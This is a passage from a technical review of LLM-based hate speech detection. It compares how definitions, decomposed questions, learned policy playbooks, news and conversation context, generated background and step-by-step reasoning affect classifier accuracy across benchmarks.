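This table shows how many points of macro-F1 each model gained or lost when the prompt included the dataset's definition.

| Model | Dynamic | Measuring Hate Speech | HateXplain | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | −0.5 | −2.7 | +3.9 | +0.1 |
| Laya | −4.4 | +1.1 | +2.7 | −2.8 |
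| Decider | +3.3 | −1.0 | −4.7 | +5.8 |
| SemIf, 2B | +0.7 | −1.2 | +19.7 | +1.5 |
| SemIf, 4B | −7.2 | +4.1 | +10.3 | −0.8 |
| Bespoke-Nimble | +5.3 | +3.3 | −1.4 | −3.7 |
| CoPE | −2.3 | −1.9 | −1.8 | −2.1 |

Of the 28 changes, 8 were significant gains, 8 were significant losses and 12 were inconclusive. Although the net changes were small, adding the definition changed between 2.8% and 28% of predictions in the six decision-model configurations. With the larger SemIf model on Dynamic, it changed the prediction from wrong to right for 7% of the texts and from right to wrong for 14%.

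Paschalides and colleagues also tried a generic definition they wrote themselves, which matched none of the datasets. In 22 of the 28 cases, it moved the score in the same direction as the dataset's own definition. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from having some definition in the prompt, and less from what the definition covers.

The experiment has two limitations. HateXplain's annotation instructions are unpublished, so the definition used for it comes from an earlier dataset with the same three labels. The comparison also excludes the two OpenAI models, which always received a definition, so it can't show whether the strongest models benefit from one.

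With definitions in the prompt, GPT-6 Sol had the highest score on Dynamic (0.90), HateXplain (0.78) and HateCheck (0.98). On Measuring Hate Speech, Decider scored 0.80 and both OpenAI models scored about 0.69. Jev scored within 1.6 points of GPT-6 Sol on HateCheck at about 3% of the cost ($0.033 per thousand texts, compared with $1.177).

### Which details help

Some parts of a definition have predictable effects. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) broke 20 published and machine-written definitions into 14 elements, such as the target, a list of protected traits, possible consequences and exceptions. It then recombined most of these elements in prompts for three small, older models. Flan-T5 did better with a definition on all three datasets, while Llama 3 did best without one on two of them.

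Adding one element to the definition usually helped with the cases that element described. When the definition excluded attacks on someone's personality or opinions, the error rate of Mistral, the third model, on misleading but harmless HateCheck sentences fell from 35% to 23%, but it missed more of the difficult hateful sentences. Mentioning irony and coded language reduced both kinds of error. An exception is therefore worth testing on hateful posts as well as on the harmless ones it is meant to protect.

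The best evidence for detailed policies comes from Majumdar and colleagues, who labelled 4,000 Bluesky posts under the platform's own categories, which include pornography and self-harm as well as intolerance and threats. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, models that received only the category descriptions flagged far too much. Detailed rules about what each category covers roughly halved the flagging and raised F1 by up to 25%. Gemini 3.5 with the full policy reached an F1 of 0.60, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's deployed system.

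Only 27 of the 1,000 random posts broke the rules, and when violations are this rare, any addition that makes a model more cautious about flagging posts tends to help. The small number of violations also makes the scores imprecise, and the scores don't measure how well the models handled intolerance in particular. Still, the annotators and the models used the same categories, so a gain here is easier to interpret than one on HateXplain.

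Moderation models don't necessarily follow a new policy. Llama Guard, a Meta model trained to flag a fixed list of harms, scored 0.14 on the random posts, while the general-purpose model it was built on scored 0.44. Llama Guard still scored lower when given Bluesky's full policy.

### Splitting the definition into questions

A definition usually contains several conditions, and a model may overlook one of them. *Decomposition* asks about each condition separately, and an ordinary program then combines the answers with a fixed rule. For HateCheck, Paschalides and colleagues used two questions, whether the text targets a protected group or one of its members, and whether it abuses that target. The rule is

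hate = targeting AND abuse

Dynamic needs three questions. They ask whether the target is a group that the definition covers (scope), whether the author means the hostility (intent), and what kind of conduct the text contains. The rule is

hate = intent AND (support for a hateful entity OR (scope AND hostile conduct))

Under HateCheck's definition, the correct answers for the post about men are yes to both targeting and abuse, so the verdict is hate. Under Dynamic's definition, the answer on intent is yes and the conduct is hostile, but the answer on scope is no because the definition excludes men. The post doesn't praise a hateful group either, so the verdict is non-hate. A moderator can see from these answers that the scope question decided the case.

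Across ten models on Dynamic, Measuring Hate Speech and HateXplain, decomposition significantly raised macro-F1 in 6 of 30 comparisons and lowered it in 11. On HateCheck it produced three losses and no gains. The OpenAI models had no significant gains on any dataset.

Five of the six gains came mainly from fewer false positives. The smaller SemIf model had labelled almost every comment in Measuring Hate Speech as hate. Decomposition corrected 1,255 of its false positives, nearly always because the model recognized abuse but answered that it wasn't based on identity. The insult to the referee in an earlier example would avoid a hate label for the same reason.

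The same requirement causes misses, because one wrong "no" can get a hateful post labeled as not hateful. If a model answers each question correctly for 90% of hateful posts and its errors are independent, it catches 81% of them with two required answers and about 73% with three. Actual losses were sometimes much larger. Laya's recall on Dynamic fell from 55% to 28%, and the most common cause was a wrong answer that the hateful text wasn't intentional. Decider's recall on HateCheck fell from 76% to 17%.

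A simpler change can often produce the same gains as decomposition. Paschalides and colleagues took three of the models, kept the single question, and used 200 labelled texts to choose a better threshold for the hate score. Decomposition significantly beat this adjusted version in only one of nine comparisons and lost to it in three. Its main advantage is that it records which answer determined each verdict, although nobody checked those answers against human ones. It also raised Jev's charges by 64% on HateCheck and 139% on Dynamic.

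### Naming the group and naming the abuse

Decision models were much better at identifying the referenced group than at classifying the abuse. On HateCheck, all six configurations identified the group with a macro-F1 above 0.92. None scored above 0.70 at distinguishing abuse of a whole group from abuse of one member, or above 0.54 at sorting Dynamic's texts into types of conduct such as threats and dehumanization.

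HateCheck makes the first task easy because its short sentences concern one of only seven groups and usually name it explicitly. The models that Atil and colleagues tested on more varied texts were much less reliable. Three of Dynamic's six conduct types are also rare, which lowers macro-F1. Here, adding a written description of each label roughly doubled Jev's scores for conduct and for group versus individual, but did not change its score for naming the group.

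Distinguishing hateful posts from merely offensive ones also remains difficult. GPT-6 Sol reached a macro-F1 of 0.604 on HateXplain's three labels. A classifier that only weighs words and short character sequences, trained on 5,000 of the dataset's posts, reached 0.639. Sol labelled 42% of the offensive posts as hate speech. Paschalides and colleagues had turned off Sol's reasoning, so it may be able to do better.

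The trained classifiers' advantage disappeared on other data. DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, scored at least 0.80 on the dataset it was trained on. After training on HateXplain, it scored 0.46 on Dynamic and 0.33 on HateCheck. It had probably learned what HateXplain's annotators counted as hate speech and which words appear in its posts, neither of which carries over to a different policy.

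### Matching the labels or following the rule

When a definition lowers a model's score, the model may have misapplied the definition, or the annotators may have departed from it, so that a model applying it correctly is marked wrong. HateDecide can't separate these cases because each text has a label under only one definition. Testing whether a model follows the definition it is given requires texts that each have a correct label under at least two definitions.

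Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, built such a test in September. They gave four models three separate rules:

- The *appearance* rule flags text that is dominated by severe or repeated sensitive language, and tolerates mild or incidental uses.
- The *intention* rule flags text whose author endorses or encourages harmful behaviour.
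- The *demonstration* rule flags text that contains practical instructions for harm.

Asking a chatbot how to get away with murder breaks the intention rule but not the demonstration rule, because the question contains no instructions. Llama 3.1 70B flagged the question under both rules.

The main measure is *different-label pair accuracy*, which is how often the model gets both verdicts right on texts where two rules require opposite verdicts. A model that gives the same verdict under both rules scores zero, and one that flips a coin for each verdict scores about 25%. This table shows the results for the intention and demonstration rules.

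| Model | Civil Comments | X-Sensitive | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% | 34% | 47% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29% | 39% | 53% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28% | 22% | 38% | 6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31% | 29% | 24% | 15% |

All four models had matched more than 89% of ToxicChat's original labels, so a model can agree closely with a benchmark even when the rule it is given barely affects its answers. The models were much better at distinguishing the appearance rule from the other two, but they still tended to flag mild swearing that this rule allowed, as if they were applying a stricter standard.

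To produce the correct answers for this test, GPT-4.1 scored each text on six features, such as the author's support for the act described, and fixed thresholds turned the scores into verdicts. On 200 texts, the majority view of five human annotators matched 84% of the intention verdicts and 98% of the demonstration verdicts, so errors in these answers probably don't explain scores as low as 7%. But the rules cover harm in general, and none defines hate speech. Applying Dynamic's and HateCheck's definitions to the same posts about men and women would be a more direct test.

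#### Training a model to read the policy

Chakrabarti and colleagues trained CoPE on contradictory policies, a method they call *contradictory example training*. They wrote a moderate policy for each of seven kinds of harm, then four stricter or looser versions. For some harms they also made variants with small changes, such as removing one group from the protected list. The same post therefore appears in training with opposite labels under different policies, and the model can succeed only by using the policy text.

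The method needs policies that leave little room for interpretation. To find ambiguities, the developers had a language model reword each policy, used a GPT-4-based tool to label posts under both wordings, and read the posts whose labels differed. They revised the policy until the F1 score between the two sets of labels exceeded 0.9.

CoPE reached an F1 of 0.91 on hate speech posts and policies held out from its training, compared with 0.87 for GPT-4o, a much larger but now old model. On Ethos, an outside dataset, both scored 0.84. These results make CoPE's losses in HateDecide harder to interpret. The Measuring Hate Speech definition includes phrases such as "prejudice-driven hostile or malicious language", which are much vaguer than the policies CoPE was trained on. CoPE may have had difficulty applying this wording, or may have applied it more literally than the annotators did.

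### Learning exceptions from mistakes

Even a clear policy doesn't settle some recurring cases, such as song lyrics or friendly insults. Instead of adding rules, a platform can show the model past decisions. In the Bluesky experiment, Gemini 3.5 did about as well with examples as with the full policy, but cost roughly three times as much. *Case as Judge* (2026) proposes an editable library of past cases. The system finds the cases most similar to a new post and classifies it by a vote of their labels, so moderators can change the policy by editing the library.

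Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, turn past mistakes into written rules. Their method, LEDGER, leaves the official policy unchanged and adds a *playbook* of about ten clauses. It works in five steps:

1. A cheap model classifies a few hundred labelled posts with the official policy alone, which separates the posts it gets right from those it gets wrong.
2. A stronger model studies both sets and writes clauses. Each has a condition, a verdict and a "do not apply when" limit.
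3. The cheap model classifies the posts again with the playbook. In each part of the policy it checks exceptions before violations, and it cites the clause it used.
4. The program counts how many errors each clause fixed and how many correct verdicts it broke. It locks reliable clauses and deletes useless ones, and the stronger model repairs the rest.
5. After two or three rounds, the program selects the playbook with the best macro-F1, minus a penalty if false positives on posts about protected groups rise by more than 10 points.

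One HateXplain clause treats swearing as normal when it expresses emphasis, affection or self-mockery, unless it is meant to insult someone. The clause corrected 19 training errors but made 3 correct verdicts wrong, and it was the only one in the final playbook that qualified for locking.

Badhe and Tiwari tested the method with Gemini 4 Argon as the writer and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the classifier.

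| | HateXplain, policy only | HateXplain, with playbook | Social Bias Frames, policy only | Social Bias Frames, with playbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Errors fixed / correct verdicts broken | – | 79 / 37 | – | 49 / 25 |
| Non-hateful posts about protected groups labelled as hate | 56 of 137 | 23 of 137 | 2 of 27 | 5 of 27 |

The gain on HateXplain is convincing, and the same playbook helped two other models that weren't used to write it. The gain on Social Bias Frames is less certain because the confidence intervals overlap. The false positive rate on posts about protected groups rose there from 7.4% to 18.5%, but with only 27 such posts the estimate is imprecise. Most errors under the official policy were missed bias against groups, so clauses were added to the playbook against stereotypes implied by jokes, puns and sarcasm. Those clauses may also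 catch some harmless posts. A stricter version, which allowed no extra false positives, still wrongly flagged 4 of the 27 posts and had a slightly lower macro-F1 than the official policy alone.

Ordering the clauses works better than using a plain list. A flat list of rules written only from errors fixed 89 verdicts on HateXplain but introduced 96 new errors. LEDGER's advantage was smaller when the stronger model rewrote the whole list each round after seeing both errors and correct verdicts. This approach reached a macro-F1 of 0.67, about one point below LEDGER, but it left more false positives on posts about protected groups (28% against 17%).

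LEDGER also needs labelled posts with group tags, and its training used the annotators' notes where they existed. The model generates the clause citation itself, so the citation doesn't prove that the clause caused the verdict.

A larger problem is that the playbook is learned from the dataset's labels, so it can drift from the policy it is supposed to interpret. The official HateXplain prompt counts content that "demeans" people for a protected trait as hate speech. One learned clause instead labels stereotyping and hostility towards migrants or other groups as offensive but not hate speech, provided that the post contains no severe slurs, incitement or claims that the group is subhuman. That clause accounted for 14 of the 23 false positives on protected groups that the playbook removed in training, but it gave the correct label for only 30 of the 63 posts for which it was cited. Because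 the clause is in plain language, a policy team can find and delete it, although some of the improvement would be lost.

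## Adding background knowledge and the surrounding conversation

A model that can recite a policy may still lack the facts needed to apply it. Suppose someone replies to a news item, "We have too many of them already. Send them back." If the item is about a shop's faulty kettles, the reply is about stock. If it is about forty Syrian families moving to the town, the commenter is calling for people to be excluded because of their nationality, which many policies treat as hate speech. A classifier that receives only the reply must label it the same way in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

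Other posts can only be understood by readers who know about a news event, a coded term or a named person. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "The Atlantic is actually a big cup of bubble tea", which alludes to enslaved people thrown overboard. In *ParsHate*, the dataset of Persian tweets, 48% of the implicit hate relies on a cultural or historical reference. A version of Llama 3 trained on the task had an F1 of 0.02 on these tweets. Its F1 on sarcasm was 0.04, so it was missing nearly all implicit hate, not just the tweets that rely on such references.

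Systems take the missing information from three places.

| Source | What the system fetches | How it joins this to the post |
|---|---|---|
| Thread or article | The comment being answered, a headline or an article | As text next to the post, or as a separate part of a prompt |
| Retrieved facts | Entries about names and terms in the post, for example from Wikipedia | As text after the post, or as a list of numbers beside the post's own |
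| Generated background | A paragraph that a language model writes about the post | In either of these ways, or by rewriting the post to include it |

Only the thread or article can show whether "them" means kettles or families. A language model generates background, such as a predicted target group, from the post alone, so it can add only what it learned elsewhere.

### Headlines and news articles

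Pérez, Luque and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection*, tested how news context affects detection in Spanish-language replies to tweets from five Argentine news outlets. Annotators read 56,869 replies to 1,238 articles about the COVID-19 pandemic and marked 8,715 as hateful. They also recorded which of eight characteristics each hateful reply attacked. The eight include political views and criminality as well as race and gender.

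The researchers trained a Spanish version of BERT on three kinds of input. The first classifier received only the reply. The second received the outlet's tweet and the reply, with a separator token between them. The third also received the article's text, with the total input limited to 512 tokens. The scores are F1, averaged over ten runs.

| | Reply only | With the outlet's tweet | With tweet and article |
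|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful or not, hate F1 | 0.655 | 0.697 | 0.681 |
| Hateful or not, macro-F1 | 0.798 | 0.822 | 0.813 |
| Attacks on criminals | 0.529 | 0.699 | 0.668 |
| Attacks on LGBTI people | 0.366 | 0.482 | 0.445 |
| Racism | 0.653 | 0.720 | 0.711 |
| Attacks on women | 0.389 | 0.421 | 0.421 |
| Attacks on political views | 0.611 | 0.625 | 0.648 |

The shortest context almost always worked best. On the yes-or-no task, hate F1 rose by 4.2 points and macro-F1 by 2.4 points. (The paper's abstract mistakenly reports the 4.2-point gain as macro-F1.) Detection of attacks on LGBTI people improved by nearly 12 points, more than any other category except attacks on criminals, but was still poor at 0.48.

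The headline helped the classifier recognize attacks on LGBTI people. Under a story about the first trans footballer in Argentina's professional league, one reply told her to go and break some legs, "boy". Without the story, a reader couldn't tell that "boy" was an insult. The headline also helped prevent false positives. The classifier that saw only the reply flagged "The corona is female" as an attack on LGBTI people, but it was a joke about a headline saying that 70% of cases were men.

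Pérez and colleagues suggest that the whole article does worse than the tweet because many people comment after reading only the headline. An article also contains much that is unrelated to the comment. Suppose someone writes "Three hours in the waiting room again. Useless." under a story about a hospital's budget, and the story mentions in passing that the hospital treats asylum seekers. The comment is about the wait, but a classifier given the full article may wrongly link the complaint and the word "useless" to asylum seekers, a group that people often attack.

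These gains probably overstate how much context helps a classifier. The annotators saw the tweet and the article, so the reply-only classifier had to reproduce judgments made with more information than it had. The paper points out that a fairer baseline would use labels from annotators who saw only the reply.

### The comment being answered

Results with conversations are weaker. In *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations*, Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen (2026) trained four multilingual classifiers on 7,388 English and Danish comment pairs, once with the reply alone and once with the parent comment included. Each classifier predicted whether the reply was hateful, whether it was constructive, and whether it agreed with the parent comment.

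Adding context changed average F1 across the three tasks by between −2.0 and +0.4 points, which the paper calls marginal and inconsistent. The results look worse for hateful replies alone, where F1 rose from 0.65 to 0.67 for the best classifier but fell for the other three, in one case from 0.55 to 0.37. The paper reports one score per classifier and no measure of variation, so the small changes may be noise. The parent comment may also have added little, because the annotation guidelines treat insults, slurs and demeaning labels as typical signs of hate, and a classifier can find those in the reply itself.

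With a large language model, the conversation can go into the prompt unchanged. Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026), in *ToxiREX*, did this with Reddit threads in six languages. Their prompt gives the original post's title and text and the conversation with each author's name, then repeats the comment to be judged and asks whether it is hate speech. They split long discussions into chains of about five comments so that annotators could read everything. The comment can be anywhere in its chain, so the prompt may include later replies. An angry reply is a strong hint that something was wrong with the comment, but a platform checking comments at the moment of posting wouldn't have it. They used the prompt to select likely toxic threads for annotation and don't compare it with a version without the conversation.

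*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) did compare the two with current models, though for toxicity and not hate speech. On 1.25 million news comments from Civil Comments, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments without the word "you" or a related form, and 51% of those with four or more such words. Comments deep in a thread address someone more often, so long exchanges looked increasingly toxic by Haiku's labels but not by the human labels.

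Adding the parent comment didn't help here, even though it shows that "you" is just the person being answered. Among replies, Haiku's labels overstated the rise in toxicity by 1.29 percentage points per level of the thread without the parent and by 1.59 with it. Claude Sonnet 5.5's error hardly changed (1.41 and 1.42). Yue then replaced "you" with "they" in both comments, for exchanges where at least one comment addressed someone. This removed only a quarter of Haiku's error, so the pronoun doesn't fully explain that error when the parent is included.

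Context had a large effect on human raters. Those who saw the parent comment labeled 1.2% of a set of replies toxic, compared with 7.2% for the original raters, who hadn't seen it. In the original ratings, replies to toxic comments were 2.48 times as likely to be labeled toxic as replies to harmless ones. This ratio rose to 3.36 when people saw the parent comment, but fell for every language model when the parent was included.

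*Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (Brook and Markov, 2025) describes a similar effect in a 2021 experiment, where annotators called 18% of posts abusive without the conversation and 10% with it. So if a benchmark's annotators saw only isolated posts, its labels will count some of a model's verdicts as wrong even though the conversation would justify them.

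### Facts from an encyclopedia

The usual way to retrieve facts is *entity linking*. A program finds names in the post, matches each to an encyclopedia entry and adds the beginning of the entry to the post. *Leveraging World Knowledge in Implicit Hate Speech Detection* reported that this method raised macro-F1 by 10 points on hate detection but lowered it by 11 points on sorting implicit hate into types.

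Brook and Markov could not reproduce the gain. On the full Implicit Hate dataset of 21,480 tweets, entity linking lowered macro-F1 from 0.72 to 0.70. The linking program found a name in only 45% of the tweets, partly because it relies on capital letters, which Twitter users often leave out. In a sample of 100 tweets, it made 79 links, 18 of them wrong, and missed 28 other names. For a tweet about Donald Trump's applications for foreign workers' visas, it supplied the definition of a trump in card games.

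Retrieval from ConceptNet, a database of everyday concepts and how they relate, did better, raising macro-F1 to 0.74. The system averaged the numerical representations of the concepts it found in a tweet and attached the average to the tweet's own representation.

A newer design lets a language model decide what to look up. *Learn Before You Judge* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this design for hateful memes, whose meaning often depends on a historical event or a public figure. For each training meme, one model writes one or two Wikipedia queries, and another uses the results to explain the text, the image and how the two work together. The detector first learns to produce these explanations, then learns to give verdicts. In the detection tests it receives only the meme, so anything it learned from Wikipedia must be stored in its weights.

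On the Hateful Memes benchmark, learning the background first raised macro-F1 from 0.75 to 0.82. When the detector also had a final round of training on borderline cases, the gain was smaller, from 0.80 to 0.83. It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the retrieved facts. The models that write the queries and explanations are given each training meme's true label and target group, and the detector learns to reproduce the queries and explanations along with the background. The first stage therefore teaches much more than facts, though this isn't label leakage, because the test memes carry no such information. Xu and colleagues removed the whole stage, but running it without Wikipedia would show what the retrieval contributes.

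### Background written by a language model

Brook and Markov mainly wanted to know whether a language model could replace the encyclopedia. They gave each tweet to Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, and asked for a short factual paragraph. They asked it to point out any implicit meaning or sarcasm, explain obscure names, and add general knowledge that makes the tweet easier to understand. They didn't mention hate speech in the prompt, to avoid hinting at the label.

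Gemini doesn't give the verdict in this design. A smaller model turns the text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a simple neural network classifies the embedding. The researchers tried four ways of combining a tweet with its background:

- *Appending* puts the background after the tweet and makes one embedding of the whole text.
- *Separate embeddings* represent the tweet and the background independently, and the classifier receives both, end to end.
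- *Fusion* inserts the embedding of the background among the words of the tweet while the model is still processing them.
- *Rewriting* has Gemini work the background into the tweet itself.

They also ran the experiment on MAMI, a collection of 10,995 memes, about half of them misogynous. The classifier received each meme's text and a one-sentence description of its image. The scores are macro-F1 for the yes-or-no task, averaged over ten runs.

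| Input or method | Implicit Hate tweets | MAMI memes |
|---|---|---|
| Post only | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Entity linking | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| ConceptNet | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Generated background, appended | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Generated background, separate embeddings | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Generated background, fusion | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Generated background, rewriting | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Gemini gives the verdict itself | 0.70 | 0.86 |

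Embedding the background separately from the text worked best on both datasets, with gains of 3 and 6 points. The background averages 78 tokens and the tweet only 17, so a single embedding of both may mostly represent the background. On tweets, the advantage over ConceptNet is only one point.

Part of the 6-point gain on memes may come from a fuller description of the picture rather than from background knowledge. Gemini saw the whole image when it wrote the background, while the post-only classifier had only one sentence about it. Asking Gemini directly whether the meme was misogynous would also have worked slightly better than giving its background to the classifier.

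#### When the background misleads

Adding the background also introduced new errors. The best system missed 158 hateful tweets that the post-only classifier had detected, and flagged 187 harmless tweets that the post-only classifier had labeled correctly. These 345 errors make up about 8% of the test set.

One of the false alarms was a tweet warning that becoming a "groyper" ruins your life. The background correctly described groypers as a far-right, white nationalist movement, and the classifier then flagged the warning as hateful. Every fact in the background was relevant, but it didn't include the attitude of the tweet's author to the movement.

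Added background can also make open hate harder to detect. The classifier missed a short tweet that called for killing all Christians after Gemini surrounded it with remarks on the size and history of Christianity, even though Gemini's text also noted that many definitions count such calls as hate speech.

The background a model supplies is sometimes false. For a meme showing Bill Cosby with a drink, Gemini identified him as a character from the sitcom *Family Matters* and explained the joke as a warning about overindulgence. The explanation left out the reference to drugging and sexual assault, and the classifier labeled the meme harmless.

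### Giving each post only the background it needs

If extra text can do harm, a system could add it selectively. Wang and colleagues sort comments into three kinds before judging them. A small model handles *shallow* comments, whose meaning is on the surface, without any background. For *targeted* comments, which refer to some event, person or group, GPT-4 writes an explanation, and a small classifier reads the comment together with it. For *context-dependent* comments, GPT-4 guesses the missing situation with the help of a list of rules and then gives the verdict. (For Chinese comments, DeepSeek-V3 takes GPT-4's place.)

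They tested the sorting by sending each kind of comment through the other two routes. These are the accuracies on posts from Social Bias Frames, with the intended route in bold.

| Kind of comment | No background | Written explanation | Guessed situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | **81.6%** | 75.2% | 88.8% |
| Targeted | 66.6% | **84.5%** | 81.6% |
| Context-dependent | 66.2% | 71.3% | **80.9%** |

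The explanation lowered accuracy on shallow comments, which fits the worry about noise. But GPT-4's guesses raised it, both here and on two of the other three datasets. The main reason not to send shallow comments to GPT-4 is therefore speed, because the small model takes a few hundredths of a second and GPT-4 takes seconds. The routes also differ in which model classifies the comment and how that model was trained, so the table can't isolate the effect of the background knowledge.

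A setting guessed by the system can't replace the actual conversation, either. One test comment reads "I'm sure you'll enjoy the new camp facilities." The dataset labels it hateful, presumably as an allusion to persecution. The system generated a harmless setting and classified the comment as not hateful. That would have been correct if the comment had appeared under a holiday advertisement, but the system can't determine where it appeared from the sentence alone.

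For memes, the information a model lacks can include what is in the image. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-MCoT*, gave a small Google model, Gemma 3 4B, the output of three tools that read the text in an image, write a caption and list the objects. On Hateful Memes, ordinary fine-tuning reached an accuracy of 74%, training with tool output and written reasoning reached 78%, and a further round of reinforcement learning raised it to 81%. The study added the tools and the reasoning together, so their separate effects are unknown. On a set of Twitter posts with images, a version that learned to call tools only for harder cases took about half as long and lost 2 points of accuracy.

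### Longer inputs and hints at the label

Context makes the input longer, and it may hint at the label without helping the classifier interpret the post. Two simple controls would separate these effects. Pairing each post with another post's context of about the same length would show the effect of length alone. As with supplied targets and explanations, running the classifier on the context without the post would show how well the context alone predicts the label. The main comparisons by Pérez and colleagues, Dencker and colleagues, and Brook and Markov include neither control.

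Length is probably the smaller problem. The full news article was much longer than the tweet but helped less, and entity linking lengthened the input but lowered the score.

Hints about the label are harder to rule out. The prompt didn't mention hate speech, but for a tweet about the extinction of the "white race", Gemini's output included the claim that such rhetoric often serves to incite violence against minorities. Gemini wasn't given the human label, so this isn't label leakage in the strict sense. But the gain may come partly from such assessments of the tweets rather than from the background facts.

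Pérez and colleagues note that in the Argentine data, words such as "transgender" or "gay" in a headline hint at what a reply is about. The researchers had also chosen articles whose comments contained slurs, so hateful replies were unusually common under them, and a classifier could learn to flag replies under any story about trans people. Adding the outlet's tweet raised average precision across the characteristics from 0.63 to 0.70 and recall from 0.50 to 0.55. Precision should have fallen if the classifier had only learned to flag replies by topic, so the headline seems to have provided some real help. Error rates for the harmless replies under those stories would show whether friendly comments about a trans footballer were wrongly flagged more often.

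## Writing the reasons before the verdict

In Brook and Markov's system, Gemini wrote about each post and a separate classifier gave the verdict. A single language model can do both jobs, explaining what a post means and then labelling it. The usual method is *chain-of-thought prompting*, which tells the model to reason in steps before answering. The simplest version adds "Let's think step by step" to the prompt.

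### Label first, reasons first and built-in reasoning

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls the two basic orders *predict-then-explain* and *explain-then-predict*. If *x* is the post, *y* the label and *z* the explanation, the model produces them like this:

Label first: P(*y* | *x*), then P(*z* | *x*, *y*)

Reasons first: P(*z* | *x*), then P(*y* | *x*, *z*)

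Roy and colleagues asked for the explanation after the verdict, so it could not change the verdict. Both products equal P(*y*, *z* | *x*), so a model with perfectly consistent probabilities would choose each label with the same probability in either order. Real models are not perfectly consistent. They do a limited amount of computation for each word, and writing the reasons first gives them more steps and more text to work from.

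A prompt's name doesn't always show whether the reasons come before the verdict. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) includes a hate speech prompt called "Zero-shot Chain of Thought" in which the model must answer "true" or "false" first and give a short explanation afterwards.

Many recent models also have a *reasoning mode*. Their developers trained them to write intermediate steps before answering, even when the prompt doesn't ask for any. A model may not reason even with this mode switched on. When *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) asked GPT-5 for a yes or no on whether a comment was toxic, with reasoning set to medium effort, the response contained no reasoning.

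The length of a model's reasoning partly reflects how difficult a decision is. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) asked six reasoning models and 1,854 people to choose between offensive posts. When the posts were similarly offensive, the models reasoned at greater length and the people took longer to respond. The correlation between human response time and reasoning length was weak for single decisions (0.15 to 0.19) but reached 0.85 to 0.93 when the researchers grouped the choices by type of offensive language. A platform could use reasoning length to find kinds of posts that need human review, but it would be a poor guide to any one post.

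### How reasoning can help and how it can mislead

Reasoning before giving a verdict ought to help most with implicit hate. One joke in Social Bias Frames describes the teller's humour as so dark that it picks cotton. To see the insult, a reader has to take "dark" as a reference to Black people, recall that enslaved people in America picked cotton, and conclude that the joke presents Black people as slaves. A model that reasons first can write down each of these connections and use it for the next, while a model that answers at once has to make them all before its first word.

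The same dependence on earlier words can carry a mistake forward. Suppose someone complains, "The people upstairs are animals." Nothing in the post suggests that the complaint is about the neighbours' ethnicity or religion. If the model starts by writing that the post dehumanizes a group, its next sentences will probably discuss dehumanization, and the verdict will follow from them.

Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, observed this kind of drift while testing models that check the safety of chatbot conversations. They cut off a model's reasoning after each token and measured how likely the model was to answer "unsafe". For one harmless text, the probability rose from 9% at the start of the reasoning to 99% by the end. The average probability also rose steadily across the harmless texts that models wrongly flagged.

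Outside hate speech, a direct test found no overall advantage in having models give their reasoning before the label. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) had models label documents and cite the evidence for each label, and compared the two orders. The order significantly changed GPT-4's accuracy on three of five datasets, mostly in favour of giving the label first. It made no significant difference for Gemini 1.5.

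### HARE: training a small model on a larger model's reasons

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *HARE*, used written reasons to train a detector. They had noticed that training on human annotations, meaning the target group and the implied statement, barely improved detection. For the cotton joke, the implied statement is that Black people are slaves, with none of the steps that lead there from the words of the joke. They thought that these gaps made the annotations hard to learn from, and had GPT-3.5 fill them:

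1. GPT-3.5 receives a training post with the instruction to explain step by step whether it is offensive. In the *free* version it sees only the post. In the *conditioned* version it also sees the human annotations, where they exist, and explains how the post leads to the implied statement.
2. GPT-3.5 then gives a verdict based on its explanation. If the verdict matches the human label, the explanation becomes training material. If not, the smaller model learns only the label for that post.
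3. The process yields up to four explanations per post for Social Bias Frames and eight for Implicit Hate, at a cost of about $40 for each version.
4. A smaller model, such as Flan-T5, learns to produce the label followed by the explanation.

These are the results for Flan-T5-large and for GPT-3.5 without training. F1 is for the hateful or offensive class.

| Model and method | Social Bias Frames, accuracy | Social Bias Frames, F1 | Implicit Hate, accuracy | Implicit Hate, F1 |
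|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, labels only | 81.7% | 0.83 | 78.4% | 0.73 |
| Flan-T5, human annotations | 83.5% | 0.84 | 80.1% | 0.73 |
| Flan-T5, free explanations | 85.2% | 0.86 | 80.5% | 0.75 |
| Flan-T5, conditioned explanations | 84.9% | 0.86 | 81.5% | 0.77 |
| GPT-3.5, direct answer | 80.1% | 0.82 | 73.6% | 0.66 |
| GPT-3.5, step by step | 73.5% | 0.79 | 74.0% | 0.67 |

The generated explanations raised F1 by about 3 points on Social Bias Frames and by 2 to 4 on Implicit Hate, compared with training on labels alone. They also helped on datasets the model hadn't been trained on. After training on Social Bias Frames, the free version scored an F1 of 0.79 on HateXplain, compared with 0.74 for the model trained only on labels. On Dynamic, the dataset written to fool classifiers, it scored 0.75 compared with 0.67.

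But the trained model writes its label first, so its explanation can't have helped it decide. The gain must come from training, where learning to write explanations changed the model's weights. An operator could therefore save compute by stopping the model after the label, without losing accuracy.

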